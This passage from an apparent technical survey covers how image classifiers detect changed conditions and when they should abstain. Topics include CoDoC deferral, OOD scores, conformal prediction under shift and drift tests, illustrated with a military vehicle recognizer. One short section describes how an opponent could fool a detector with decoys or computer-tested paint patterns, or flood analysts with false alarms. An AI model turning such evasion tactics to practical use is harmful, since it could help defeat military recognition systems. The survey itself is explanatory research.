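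The argument is therefore right about the refusals but unfair to the clinics. Withholding an answer was sensible for many of these images. Sending every patient to another clinic was a separate decision, and the team improved on it without making the model guess. Poor light and slow connections were also common in the places where the system was supposed to work. To judge the threshold, researchers would need to know how many of the refused images specialists could read, and how often the model would have been right on them.

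### Learning when to defer

A quality check is based only on the image, not on whether the person who receives a refused case will do any better than the system. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, developed a method that takes this into account, called CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow). *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023.

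CoDoC adds a second, much simpler model to an existing diagnostic AI. The second model uses the AI's confidence score, not the image, to decide whether to accept the AI's answer or defer to a clinician. Training it requires past cases that include the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test.

Suppose the score z is high enough for the AI to report disease. Deferring then changes the result only if the clinician would call the patient healthy. CoDoC maximizes a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, with weight λ on sensitivity, so it should defer when

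(1 − λ) · p(z, clinician says healthy | healthy) > λ · p(z, clinician says healthy | sick)

The left side is the false alarms that the clinician would correct, and the right side is the real cases that the clinician would miss. Suppose that, for scores around 0.6, clinicians would correctly clear 2% of all healthy patients and wrongly clear 1% of all sick ones. If λ is 0.5, the left side is 1% and the right side is 0.5%, so CoDoC defers to the clinician. If λ is 0.8, the left side is 0.4% and the right side is 0.8%, so CoDoC keeps the AI's answer. For low scores, where the AI reports no disease, CoDoC compares the cases missed by the AI that a clinician would find with the false alarms that the clinician would add.

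Sick patients are rare in screening data, so estimates of these probabilities can be erratic. CoDoC smooths them across neighboring scores, which makes the rule less dependent on a few unusual cases.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the method on past mammograms and on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh. Each cell in the table gives sensitivity, then specificity.

| Test | CoDoC | Clinicians alone | AI alone |
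|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, deferring to the usual two readers | 68.3%, 96.9% | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% |
| US mammograms, first dataset | 50.0%, 91.2% | 50.0%, 88.0% | 48.3%, 86.3% |
| US mammograms, second dataset and a different AI | 96.7%, 90.9% | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, first of five AI products | 90.5%, 68.3% | 89.4%, 62.4% | 90.9%, 65.6% |

The British test is the most convincing. It included 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer. CoDoC found about as many cancers as the two readers and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The preprint reports 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities in the table work out to about 20%. The second American test set contained only about 30 cancers, so the 10-point difference in sensitivity between CoDoC and the AI alone amounts to about three women.

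For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five AI products. With the other two, no rule based on the confidence score could have helped significantly. Deferral can only work if the score helps predict when the clinician is more likely than the AI to be right. These results come from records of past cases, so CoDoC did not affect any patient's care. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the setting as hypothetical.

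CoDoC would not have solved the Thai clinics' problem by itself. Its objective includes only sensitivity and specificity, so a deferral that takes a radiologist a few minutes counts the same as one that requires a patient to travel for a day. A clinic would have to account for that time when it sets the rule.

### Why a new site needs its own labeled cases

The deferral rule depends on how the AI's scores relate to the correct diagnoses and on how good the local clinicians are, and both can change between sites. If a new camera causes the AI to give wrong answers with high scores, a rule from the old site will keep accepting them, because the second model receives only the score. A rule designed for deferring to retina specialists may work poorly where deferred cases go to a nurse.

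Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC's benefits held across countries, diseases and AI products. This shows that the method works in several settings, but not that a rule learned in one setting works in another. For the second American dataset, for example, they trained the deferral model on 7,074 exams from that dataset.

Collecting such cases takes time. In the British data, about 2% of women had cancer, so the 12,169 cases used to fit the rule included only 243 cancers. Someone also has to check whether patients whom both the AI and the clinician called healthy were in fact healthy, and the British test relied on 39 months of follow-up for this.

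An army would face the same problem, with a less reliable way to confirm the right answers. If one vehicle in 100 is a tank, the army would need about 24,300 vehicles to get 243 tanks. For each vehicle, it would need the recognizer's score, an analyst's independent label and a confirmed identity. It could start by having analysts label every image from the new theater, whatever the recognizer's confidence, and checking a random sample against another source. The recognizer would save no labor during that period, but the army would learn where its analysts do better than the software.

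## Detecting that conditions have changed

In a new theater, an army may wait weeks for enough confirmed labels to measure a recognizer's accuracy. Until then, it can check whether present conditions match those in which developers trained and tested the model, a task known as context detection. The simplest check needs only each image's metadata. Others need the network's internal values, maps of the environment, a batch of recent images or the original labeled test set.

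### Checking an image's metadata

Drones and satellites record the place, date, viewing angle and sensor settings of each image. If developers keep a record of the conditions they have tested, software can check these details against it before the model runs. Examples include Shaya's angle-gap rule for radar and comparing a satellite image's date with a crop calendar.

The record has to list combinations of conditions. If developers tested a model over desert at 30° and over forest at 60°, separate lists of places and angles would make forest at 30° look tested when it wasn't. Five regions, four seasons, four angles and three sensors make 240 combinations, and 100 labeled images of each would total 24,000. Most records will therefore have gaps, and developers need evidence about which gaps matter. In the radar tests, a new frequency band reduced accuracy far less than a new scene did.

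An opponent can't easily alter metadata. Painting a vehicle doesn't change the date or the camera's angle, although jamming can falsify a drone's position. But metadata doesn't describe what the image shows. The place, angle and sensor stay the same when snow falls overnight, a vehicle gets a new paint pattern or an unknown vehicle appears.

### Scoring a single image

To catch changes in the image itself, a detector computes a familiarity score from the recognizer's own numbers. The simplest score is the model's ordinary softmax confidence, which can be high even when the evidence for every class is weak. The energy score takes that weakness into account:

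E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The two sets of logits from the first section, (4, 2, 1) and (−6, −8, −9), give the same confidence, but their energies are −4.2 and 5.8. The higher energy marks the second image as less familiar.

Distance scores use the network's features, the list of numbers that it computes just before the logits. Write e(x) for the features of image x, μ_c for the average features of class c in the training set, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis score, in the form given by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, is

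s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

A score near zero means the image lies close to a known class. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to features that vary a lot. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to the squared distance when it occurs in the first feature but only 1 when it occurs in the second. Another version measures the distance to the nearest training images instead of the class averages.

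Another option is to train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. They should agree where the training data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this method with less computation. Li and colleagues object that disagreement measures uncertainty about which known label fits, not whether the image is unfamiliar. As the training set grows, the networks agree more closely on everything, including objects absent from the training data. In their experiment with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, adding training data made disagreement less effective at detecting unfamiliar images.

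### Recent comparisons of the scores

No score for detecting unknown objects is clearly the best. *TriScore* (2026) compares methods on four sets of small images, mostly of everyday objects, with some classes left out of training. The average AUROC for telling unknown objects from known ones was 83.4% for softmax confidence, 84.6% for energy, 84.9% for nearest-neighbor distance and 83.5% for the paper's new method. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of known objects, the nearest-neighbor method missed 49% of the unknown ones.

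Results on radar images are less consistent. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) used two collections of ship images, FUSARShip (resolution about 1.5 m) and OpenSARShip (about 20 m). They trained classifiers on two of three ship types and tested whether four scores could detect the third. The table gives the AUROC.

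| Collection and unknown type | Softmax confidence | Monte Carlo dropout | Distance to nearest class average | Distance to overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip, cargo | 62.9% | 51.7% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| FUSARShip, fishing | 42.1% | 49.0% | 66.3% | 58.1% |
| FUSARShip, tanker | 42.5% | 50.2% | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| OpenSARShip, cargo | 45.8% | 49.8% | 57.9% | 55.6% |
| OpenSARShip, fishing | 75.0% | 52.0% | 82.9% | 83.7% |
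| OpenSARShip, tanker | 58.4% | 51.5% | 48.0% | 48.7% |

Distance to the nearest class average did best overall, but its results for tankers ranged from 87.9% in one collection to slightly worse than guessing in the other. Softmax confidence ranked the unknown ships as more familiar than the known ones in three of the six tests. These figures also overstate the performance a user could expect, because each is the best result from six pretrained models, and a user would have to choose a model without knowing which unknown ships would appear. The variation supports Awais and colleagues' advice to hold out every class in turn, since a developer who had tested only on FUSARShip's tankers would have greatly overestimated performance elsewhere.

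For known ship types, the distance scores were often little better than chance at finding wrong labels. They can supplement ordinary confidence scores but not replace them.

The ranking of detectors changes again on satellite photographs. In *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on 17 shifts, including moves between regions, different disasters and missing land-cover classes. For missing classes, the average AUROC was 90% for softmax confidence, 89% for energy and 85% for Mahalanobis distance. They report an average of 95% for their own method, TARDIS, but its ten individual results average 88%, so its lead over softmax confidence is doubtful.

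TARDIS scored 56% when highways were the missing class. Even a version trained with the correct familiar and unfamiliar labels reached only 63%, so the network's features contained little information that distinguished highways. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *RS-OOD* that detectors developed for ordinary photographs are poorly suited to overhead imagery, partly because overhead scenes have structure at many scales.

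### Mapping where a model applies

Environmental scientists often train a model on measurements from a few sites and then use it to map a whole continent. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a way to mark the parts of such a map that the measurements don't support. They describe every location by the variables the model uses, such as temperature and rainfall, scale these to comparable units and multiply each by its importance in the model. The dissimilarity index of a new location k is then

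DIₖ = dₖ / d̄

where dₖ is the distance to the most similar training point and d̄ is the average distance between training points. These are distances in climate, not kilometers. In their illustration the nearest training point is 2.46 away and the average is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. The new location differs more from its closest match than two training points typically differ from each other.

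The area of applicability consists of all locations whose index is below a threshold. Meyer and Pebesma set this threshold using the groups from cross-validation, in which each group of training points takes a turn as the test set. They calculate each training point's index using only points from other groups, then use the 95th percentile of those values as the threshold. Across 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, the average error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002, while errors outside were considerably higher. The version published in 2021 instead uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, according to *waywiser* (2023).

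The map's area and estimated error both depend on how the data are grouped. If near-duplicates fall into different groups, the distances between groups are tiny, so the method produces a small area with a low estimated error. Holding out whole regions produces a larger area with a higher estimated error. Either result can be correct, but a user has to read the area together with its error.

A single odd training point could make a large region look supported. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that also counts how many training points lie within the threshold of each new location.

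Meyer and Pebesma's work also shows a weakness of using disagreement to detect changed conditions. A random forest, a model made of many decision trees, had prediction intervals of constant width outside the range of its training data. Each tree extends the value it learned at the edge of that range, so the trees don't disagree more as conditions move further from the training data.

An army could adapt the index by describing each scene by its terrain, vegetation, temperature, sun height and viewing angle. It would have to use test results to estimate how much each variable matters, because an image recognizer doesn't take these variables as inputs. The simulations used climate variables and random forests, so the 95th percentile might not be a suitable cutoff for a recognizer.

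### Comparing whole regions with optimal transport

The dissimilarity index treats one location at a time. Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, compare whole regions using optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one collection of images into another. If πᵢⱼ is the share moved from image i in the training region to image j in the new region, and cᵢⱼ is the difference between those images, the distance is

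OT = min Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ

where the minimum is over all plans whose shares add up correctly in both regions. Suppose one region is half desert and half farmland, and another is 20% desert and 80% farmland. The cheapest plan leaves most images matched with their own kind and moves 30% from desert to farmland. If desert and farmland differ by 1, the distance is 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues calculated a distance from differences between images, between locations or both. To compare locations, they used GeoCLIP, a network that converts coordinates into features that reflect what photographs taken there tend to look like. They tested whether the distance predicted how much accuracy a model loses when it moves between countries. On satellite images from 25 countries, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy loss was 0.65 with GeoCLIP and 0.46 with image features. It was 0.24 with ordinary geographic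 distance, which suggests that nearby countries are not necessarily similar.

The GeoCLIP version needs only coordinates, so an army could use it before flying any missions. The army could also use it to choose training data. In tests on ordinary photographs, models trained on countries selected by the method did better than models trained on randomly chosen countries.

The predictions are still rough. On the satellite images, GeoCLIP distance accounted for 41% of the variation in accuracy loss, and on photographs of common objects from 19 countries, the best version had a rank correlation of 0.38. Coordinates also contain no date, so the predicted distance does not change between January and July or after a battle.

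TARDIS can map smaller areas from the images themselves. It pools features from the training images and unlabeled new images, then sorts them into clusters. New images in clusters with few training images count as unfamiliar, and a simple classifier learns to recognize them. Ekim and colleagues applied TARDIS to a model that outlines farm fields, using 1,200 image patches from random places around the world. It flagged many deserts and polar regions, which makes sense for a model trained on farmland. The patches had no labels, so the map doesn't show where the model was wrong. TARDIS could screen mainland Africa in under four hours on one graphics processor.

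### Why most single-image alarms can be false

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar images are rare, as the tank alarm does on a road with few tanks. Suppose 1% of images are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. In 10,000 images, it raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct.

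That detector is much better than those in the recent comparisons. The nearest-neighbor method in *TriScore* detected about half of the unknown objects at the same false alarm rate, so only 9% of its alarms would be correct. With ten of every eleven alarms false, an analyst would soon stop checking them carefully.

The share of correct alarms rises when more images are unfamiliar. If half the images come from unfamiliar conditions, 95% of the first detector's alarms are correct. After a change of theater, almost every image may be unfamiliar, so the useful signal is a rise in the overall alarm rate.

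### Testing a batch of images

Suppose a detector raises 5 alarms per 100 images in familiar conditions and 15 per 100 over a new area. One alarm means little. But if the 100 images are independent, the number of alarms in familiar conditions has a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2.2

and the rise of 10 alarms is about 4.6 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce 15 or more alarms in only about one batch in 7,000. A weak signal from each image can therefore become strong evidence over a patrol.

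Successive video frames are not independent. At 30 frames a second, 100 frames cover about three seconds and may show one truck on one patch of road. If the 100 images are ten scenes with ten nearly identical frames each, they contain about as much information as ten images. The standard deviation of the alarm rate then grows from 2.2 to 6.9 percentage points, so the same rise is only 1.5 standard deviations. A system should therefore count scenes or flights rather than frames. It also needs a baseline from many ordinary days, since haze or a low sun can raise the alarm rate even where the recognizer works well.

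Two-sample tests compare two batches of images, rather than only their alarm counts, to assess whether both came from the same distribution. Images contain too many pixels to compare directly, so a network first reduces each one to a short list of numbers. In *Failing Loudly*, an early comparison of methods, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found that a pretrained classifier worked best for this step. They also trained classifiers to tell old data from new. If such a classifier can tell them apart on images it hasn't seen, the data have changed, and the images it separates most confidently can help a person see how.

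These tests can need thousands of images, as in the Toronto hospital study. With enough images, however, they will detect differences too small to matter.

A system can also track how often the model predicts each class. Let q be the share of vehicles that the model calls tanks, r the share of real tanks it catches and f the share of other vehicles it wrongly calls tanks. If tanks and other vehicles look the same as before, the true share of tanks is

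π = (q − f) / (r − f)

The tank alarm from the first section has r = 90% and f = 5%. If it fires on 13.5% of vehicles, about 10% are tanks. If it fires on only 2%, the formula gives −3.5%, which is impossible. With a large enough batch, such a result shows that the error rates have changed, perhaps because the model now misses tanks or rarely mistakes other vehicles for them. A plausible result doesn't prove that the rates are unchanged, since more tanks and more false alarms can produce the same q. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) develops more precise estimates for unlabeled populations, but these also rely on each class looking the same as before.

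### Estimating accuracy without labels

An army would rather have an estimate of a model's accuracy than a warning that conditions have changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes several ways to estimate accuracy from labeled test data and unlabeled new images. Most of these methods assume that no concept shift has occurred.

Importance weighting counts a test image more heavily if images like it are common in the new theater:

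estimated accuracy = Σᵢ wᵢ · correctᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = p_deploy(xᵢ) / p_train(xᵢ)

Here correctᵢ is 1 if the model labeled test image i correctly and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the model is 90% accurate on a test set's 80 sand images and 50% accurate on its 20 snow images, which makes its overall accuracy 82%. In a theater where 70% of images show snow and 30% show sand, each snow image gets a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 and each sand image 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the estimated accuracy is 62%.

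That estimate depends mostly on 20 snow images, so its standard error is about 8 percentage points. If the test set contained no snow, the method could not estimate accuracy on snow. The method works best for the easier kind of move, where the new theater is a different mixture of familiar conditions.

Other methods estimate accuracy from a model's confidence scores, using a relationship between the two fitted on labeled data. That relationship may not hold when conditions change. When wrong-season images cut the crop model's accuracy at Kearney, Nebraska, from 84% to 36%, an estimate based on average confidence would have been about 40 percentage points too high.

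*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) weights the training data more cautiously. It changes the data's distribution only as much as needed to match selected statistics of the new data, which keeps a few images from receiving enormous weights. Across several shifts, its error estimates were 30% to 70% better than those of leading methods, but this improvement is relative, so the error in those estimates could still be large. The paper also notes that the problem has no well-defined answer if the new data can differ arbitrarily from the old.

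A small labeled sample can confirm a large drop in accuracy that these methods only estimate. If the true accuracy is 36%, checking 50 randomly chosen independent images gives an accuracy estimate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That is easily precise enough to show that accuracy is no longer 84%, and it requires no assumption about how conditions changed.

### Limits from learning theory

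A detector trains only on familiar images but has to recognize unfamiliar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is possible. It defines detection as learnable if some algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best available detector, given enough training data, whatever unfamiliar data it later encounters from a given range of possibilities.

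Mathematical proofs show that no algorithm can learn to detect every possible kind of unfamiliar data if familiar and unfamiliar images can overlap. For example, a known tank and an unknown vehicle under the same netting might produce identical images, and no rule based on the image could then be right about both. Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap, because the training data don't show where the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar lies. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) found that under a weaker definition of learning, detection becomes learnable in some of these cases but not in others.

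Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, so these theorems don't mean that every detector fails. They conclude that no one should expect a single algorithm to work everywhere. For example, a detector that flags a photograph of a kitchen as unfamiliar may still fail to flag a new type of tank.

### Harmful changes that raise no alarm

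A classifier is trained to keep features that separate its known classes, so it may discard others. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 54%, because the network hadn't learned features that distinguish dogs from cats. Similarly, a recognizer that separates tanks from trucks by their tracks could label a tracked excavator a tank with high confidence, and the features it extracts could look typical of a tank.

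Larger models reduce this problem slowly. On photographs of new classes chosen to resemble the training images, a classifier using features from the largest DINOv2 model tested had an AUROC more than 5 points below perfect, even though it was trained on images correctly labeled as familiar or unfamiliar. No score based only on those features could have closed that gap.

One proposed remedy is to train the network to give low-confidence predictions on examples of unfamiliar objects. In Li and colleagues' tests, this improved detection of most kinds of new object, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. That loss would outweigh the gain for a recognizer that has to identify known vehicles in snow.

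A concept shift, as when a barracks becomes a school, may leave nothing in the image for any of these scores to detect.

### Alarms about harmless changes

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, measured the opposite error. The researchers trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types with heavy random noise added. They measured how far each training image's features were from those of its nearest neighbor in the training set, and flagged a new image as unfamiliar if its distance to the nearest training image was greater than 99% of those distances. The table gives the range across four networks.

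| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1% to 2% | 94% to 96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48% to 92% | 91% to 99% |
| Real, at similar angles | 16% to 32% | 69% to 87% |
| Real, at a steeper angle | 82% to 96% | 26% to 81% |

Removing the noise set off far more alarms than switching to real images did, yet the networks were more accurate on the noiseless images than on the real ones. A noiseless image is unlike the training data but easy to classify. At the steeper angle, the network with the most alarms was also the most accurate, though that test had only 114 images of two vehicle types.

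Among the real images at similar angles, flagged images were 10 to 24 percentage points less likely to be labeled correctly than unflagged ones. The score therefore helped identify which images within one set of conditions were more likely to be mislabeled, but the share of images flagged was a poor guide to which set of conditions would cause more errors. An army that stopped using its recognizer whenever alarms became common could lose a system that still worked.

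### An opponent who avoids detection

The overlap of features also lets an opponent evade the detector. A decoy that reproduces the cues the recognizer uses for a tank will probably have features close to those of real tanks, so a detector based on distance will not flag it. An opponent with a copy of the software could test paint patterns on a computer until one produced both a wrong label and an ordinary score. The opponent could also cause false alarms, for example by covering harmless vehicles with strange patterns, until analysts ignore the warnings.

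A gradual change is harder to catch if the system keeps updating its baseline. Suppose a fleet adopts new camouflage over ten weeks, and the alarm rate rises by one point a week, from 5 to 15 per 100 independent images. Each weekly rise is less than half a standard deviation and looks like chance, but the final rate is 4.6 standard deviations above the rate in the original tests. A system should therefore keep its original baseline, even if it also uses a recent one to account for seasonal changes.

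## Deciding when to give no answer

A familiarity score or a batch test only produces a warning. The system still has to label each image or abstain. The right choice depends on the probability that the label is correct and on the consequences of a wrong label and of no label.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and abstaining costs c, which might represent an analyst's time. If the most likely label has a probability p of being correct, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Answering is therefore worthwhile when 1 − p ≤ c, or

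p ≥ 1 − c

Chow's rule is named for C. K. Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) studied the balance between errors and refusals. Under this rule, the system should answer when its most likely label has at least a 1 − c chance of being correct, where c is the penalty for giving no answer as a fraction of the penalty for a wrong one. If c is 0.2, that chance must be at least 80%.

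The rule requires the true probability that an answer is correct, but a recognizer outputs only its confidence, so applying the threshold to confidence can lead to the wrong decision when the model is miscalibrated. For example, a model might report a confidence of 0.9 but be right a quarter of the time, which is roughly what a general described after the Air Force test. Because its confidence is above 0.8, the system answers, with an expected loss of 0.75, compared with 0.2 for abstaining.

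*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds would help with a recognizer that is overconfident about tanks but not about trucks. But setting them requires labeled images, and those from the old theater may give the wrong thresholds for the new one.

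### Risk-coverage curves

Developers often don't know c in advance, so they look at every possible threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of images that the system answers. If the confidence scores are useful, it also lowers selective risk, the error rate among the answered images. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

The table below uses invented data for 100 images from a familiar range and 100 from a new theater. The system first answers the images it is most confident about. The last column shows the lowest possible risk in the new theater, which the system would reach if it answered every image it gets right before any it gets wrong.

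| Images answered | Errors, familiar range | Risk, familiar range | Errors, new theater | Risk, new theater | Risk, new theater, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 8 | 40% | 0% |
| 40 | 2 | 5% | 16 | 40% | 0% |
| 60 | 6 | 10% | 27 | 45% | 20% |
| 80 | 12 | 15% | 40 | 50% | 40% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 52 | 52% | 52% |

On the familiar range, the curve rises steadily from 0% to 20%, so an army that can accept 10% errors can let the system answer 60% of the images. In the new theater, the curve starts at 40% and is almost flat. Abstaining more often barely helps there, because the confidence scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

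Rabanser and Papernot studied the gap between a real curve and the perfect one in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025). Any recalibration that keeps the images in the same order of confidence leaves the gap unchanged. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly, but in their tests it left the gap about the same while greatly reducing calibration error. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it reordered the images. In the example above, recalibration could correct the confidence from 0.9 to 0.25. The system would then abstain and avoid the errors, but it still couldn't tell which quarter of its labels were right.

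Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs and on tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, and found that the gap between the curve and the perfect one also grew as the shift got stronger. They recommend pairing abstention with shift detection or a more robust ranking. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) reports that scores based on likelihood ratios gave a consistently better tradeoff than other methods on photographs with changed styles and on new classes.

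### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, gives a list of possible labels instead of one label, with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. For a classifier, a simple version works as follows:

1. Set aside labeled images that the model did not train on, say 99 of them. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. If the model gave the correct label 70%, the score is 0.3.
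2. Sort the scores and choose a cutoff q. With n images and an accepted failure rate of α, the cutoff is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, that is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.8.
3. For a new image, list every label whose score would be at most q. Here that means every label with a probability of at least 20%.

An image with 84% for tank, 11% for truck and 4% for carrier gets the list {tank}. An image with 50%, 35% and 15% gets {tank, truck}. The guarantee is

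P(correct label is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

Researchers call this probability "coverage" too, which is easy to confuse with the share of images answered, so "hit rate" is a clearer name. The guarantee holds because the new image's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor model produces longer lists.

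The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 images is equally probable. Images drawn at random from the same source meet this condition.

Even on familiar data, the guarantee applies only on average. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested it on seven skin conditions. The overall hit rate matched the target, but the rate was too high for harmless moles, the most common class, and too low for melanomas. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a standard tutorial, notes that in general no method can guarantee the hit rate for each individual input without assumptions about the data.

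A system could answer when the list has one label and abstain otherwise, but Mehrtens and colleagues advise against this because the guarantee doesn't apply to the one-label lists on their own. With two classes, a 90% hit rate could come from 80% correct single labels, 10% wrong single labels and 10% lists with both. It could also come from 90% lists with both labels and 10% single labels, all of them wrong. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend choosing a confidence threshold directly and using labeled images to show that accuracy above it is high enough. That method also assumes that conditions stay the same.

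### Why the guarantee fails in a new theater

Suppose an army sets the cutoff at 0.8 using desert images, then moves to a theater with snow. If the model gives the correct label a probability below 20% on 40% of the new images, the hit rate falls to 60%. The lists might still be short, in which case their length wouldn't reveal the problem. If a vehicle type was missing from the training data, no list can include it, so the hit rate for that type is zero.

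Experiments show how far the hit rate can fall when the data change. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) aimed for a 90% hit rate when predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections. They got 90.2% on data like the calibration data and 82.2% on a deliberately shifted sample. In *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, Yang and Jin (2026) tested satellite images from six groups of countries. The hit rate of lists based on data-rich regions such as the Americas was far below the target elsewhere. When they estimated wealth from satellite images, the hit rate fell as low as about 60% when moving between urban and rural areas.

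It is hard to predict how bad the failure will be. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain classifiers through the first months of COVID-19. Their hit rates fell by between less than 1% and more than 70%. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight cases, but the size of the detected shift barely correlated with the drop in hit rate (0.19 at most). In the worst cases, the models' predictions became more certain as they became wrong.

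The most reliable fix is to recalibrate with local labels. Mehrtens and colleagues found that the guarantee failed on tumor slides from two new clinics, and also when only the share of each class changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored it, but they note that those images might be more useful as training data. An army with 1,000 labeled images from a new theater would also have to choose whether to use them for recalibration or training.

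### Giving old images new weights

Without labeled images from the new theater, a developer can try to weight the old ones to resemble it. Tibshirani and colleagues weight each calibration image by w, as in importance weighting, and use the weighted scores to set the cutoff. With the exact weights, the hit rate in their experiment returned to 90.8%. The method assumes no concept shift. It also needs overlap, because w has no finite value for a new image unlike anything in the old data.

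Weak overlap also causes trouble. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common formula for how many equally weighted images a weighted set is worth:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the earlier example of 80 sand images, 20 snow images and a theater where 70% of images show snow, the weights of 0.375 for sand and 3.5 for snow reduce the effective sample size from 100 images to about 39. If only two of the 100 images show snow, each of those two gets a weight of 35 and the effective sample size falls to about four.

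Their method accounts for this by counting the new image as a possible extreme, with its own weight. With two snow images in the set, a new snow image would carry 35/(100 + 35), or 26%, of the total weight. That is more than the accepted failure rate of 10%, so the list would include every vehicle type, which would satisfy the guarantee but not help identify the vehicle.

In practice, developers have to estimate the weights from unlabeled images, so the guarantee depends on how good the estimate is. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) shows that the hit rate can fall well below the target when the weights are very large or are learned from data. Capping the weights, and raising the target slightly to compensate, gave more stable results, including on wildlife-camera images. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) restricts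 the correction to new cases that resemble old ones and leaves out the rest. On predictions about molecules, this more than halved the difference between the actual and target hit rates.

*Certify or Refuse* (2026) takes a similar position. Its method either certifies a limit on the error rate or gives no certificate, and the paper doesn't count abstaining on everything as a success. Like importance weighting, these methods can't make up for conditions missing from the data. An army with no photographs of snow would get either no certificate or one based on a false assumption.

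Another repair, used by Yang and Jin, is to calibrate separately on several regions and include a label if any region's list would include it. The resulting list is valid for any mixture of those regions, but the method requires labeled data from each and has no guarantee for other regions. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) used five regions and 62 types of land use. The lists contained the correct label 88.6% of the time against a target of 90%, with lower rates in Asia and Europe, and the median list had about seven labels. A list that long can help someone check a map, but a list of vehicles that includes both a tank and a bus can't support a decision to strike. Methods that protect against every shift up to a certain size tend to produce even longer lists, according to *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025).

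### Learning from errors as they occur

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the failure rate after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the list missed the correct answer and 0 if it didn't. With a target α of 0.1 and their step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and lengthens future lists, while a hit raises it by 0.0005 and shortens them. They prove that the long-run miss rate approaches the target however the data change, even if an opponent controls the changes.

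The proof is weaker over short periods. After T predictions, the average failure rate can differ from the target by up to

(0.9 + γ) / (Tγ) = 181 / T

This worst-case limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 labeled predictions and falls to one point after 18,100. Adaptation is usually faster, but *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes most existing methods as slow to adapt.

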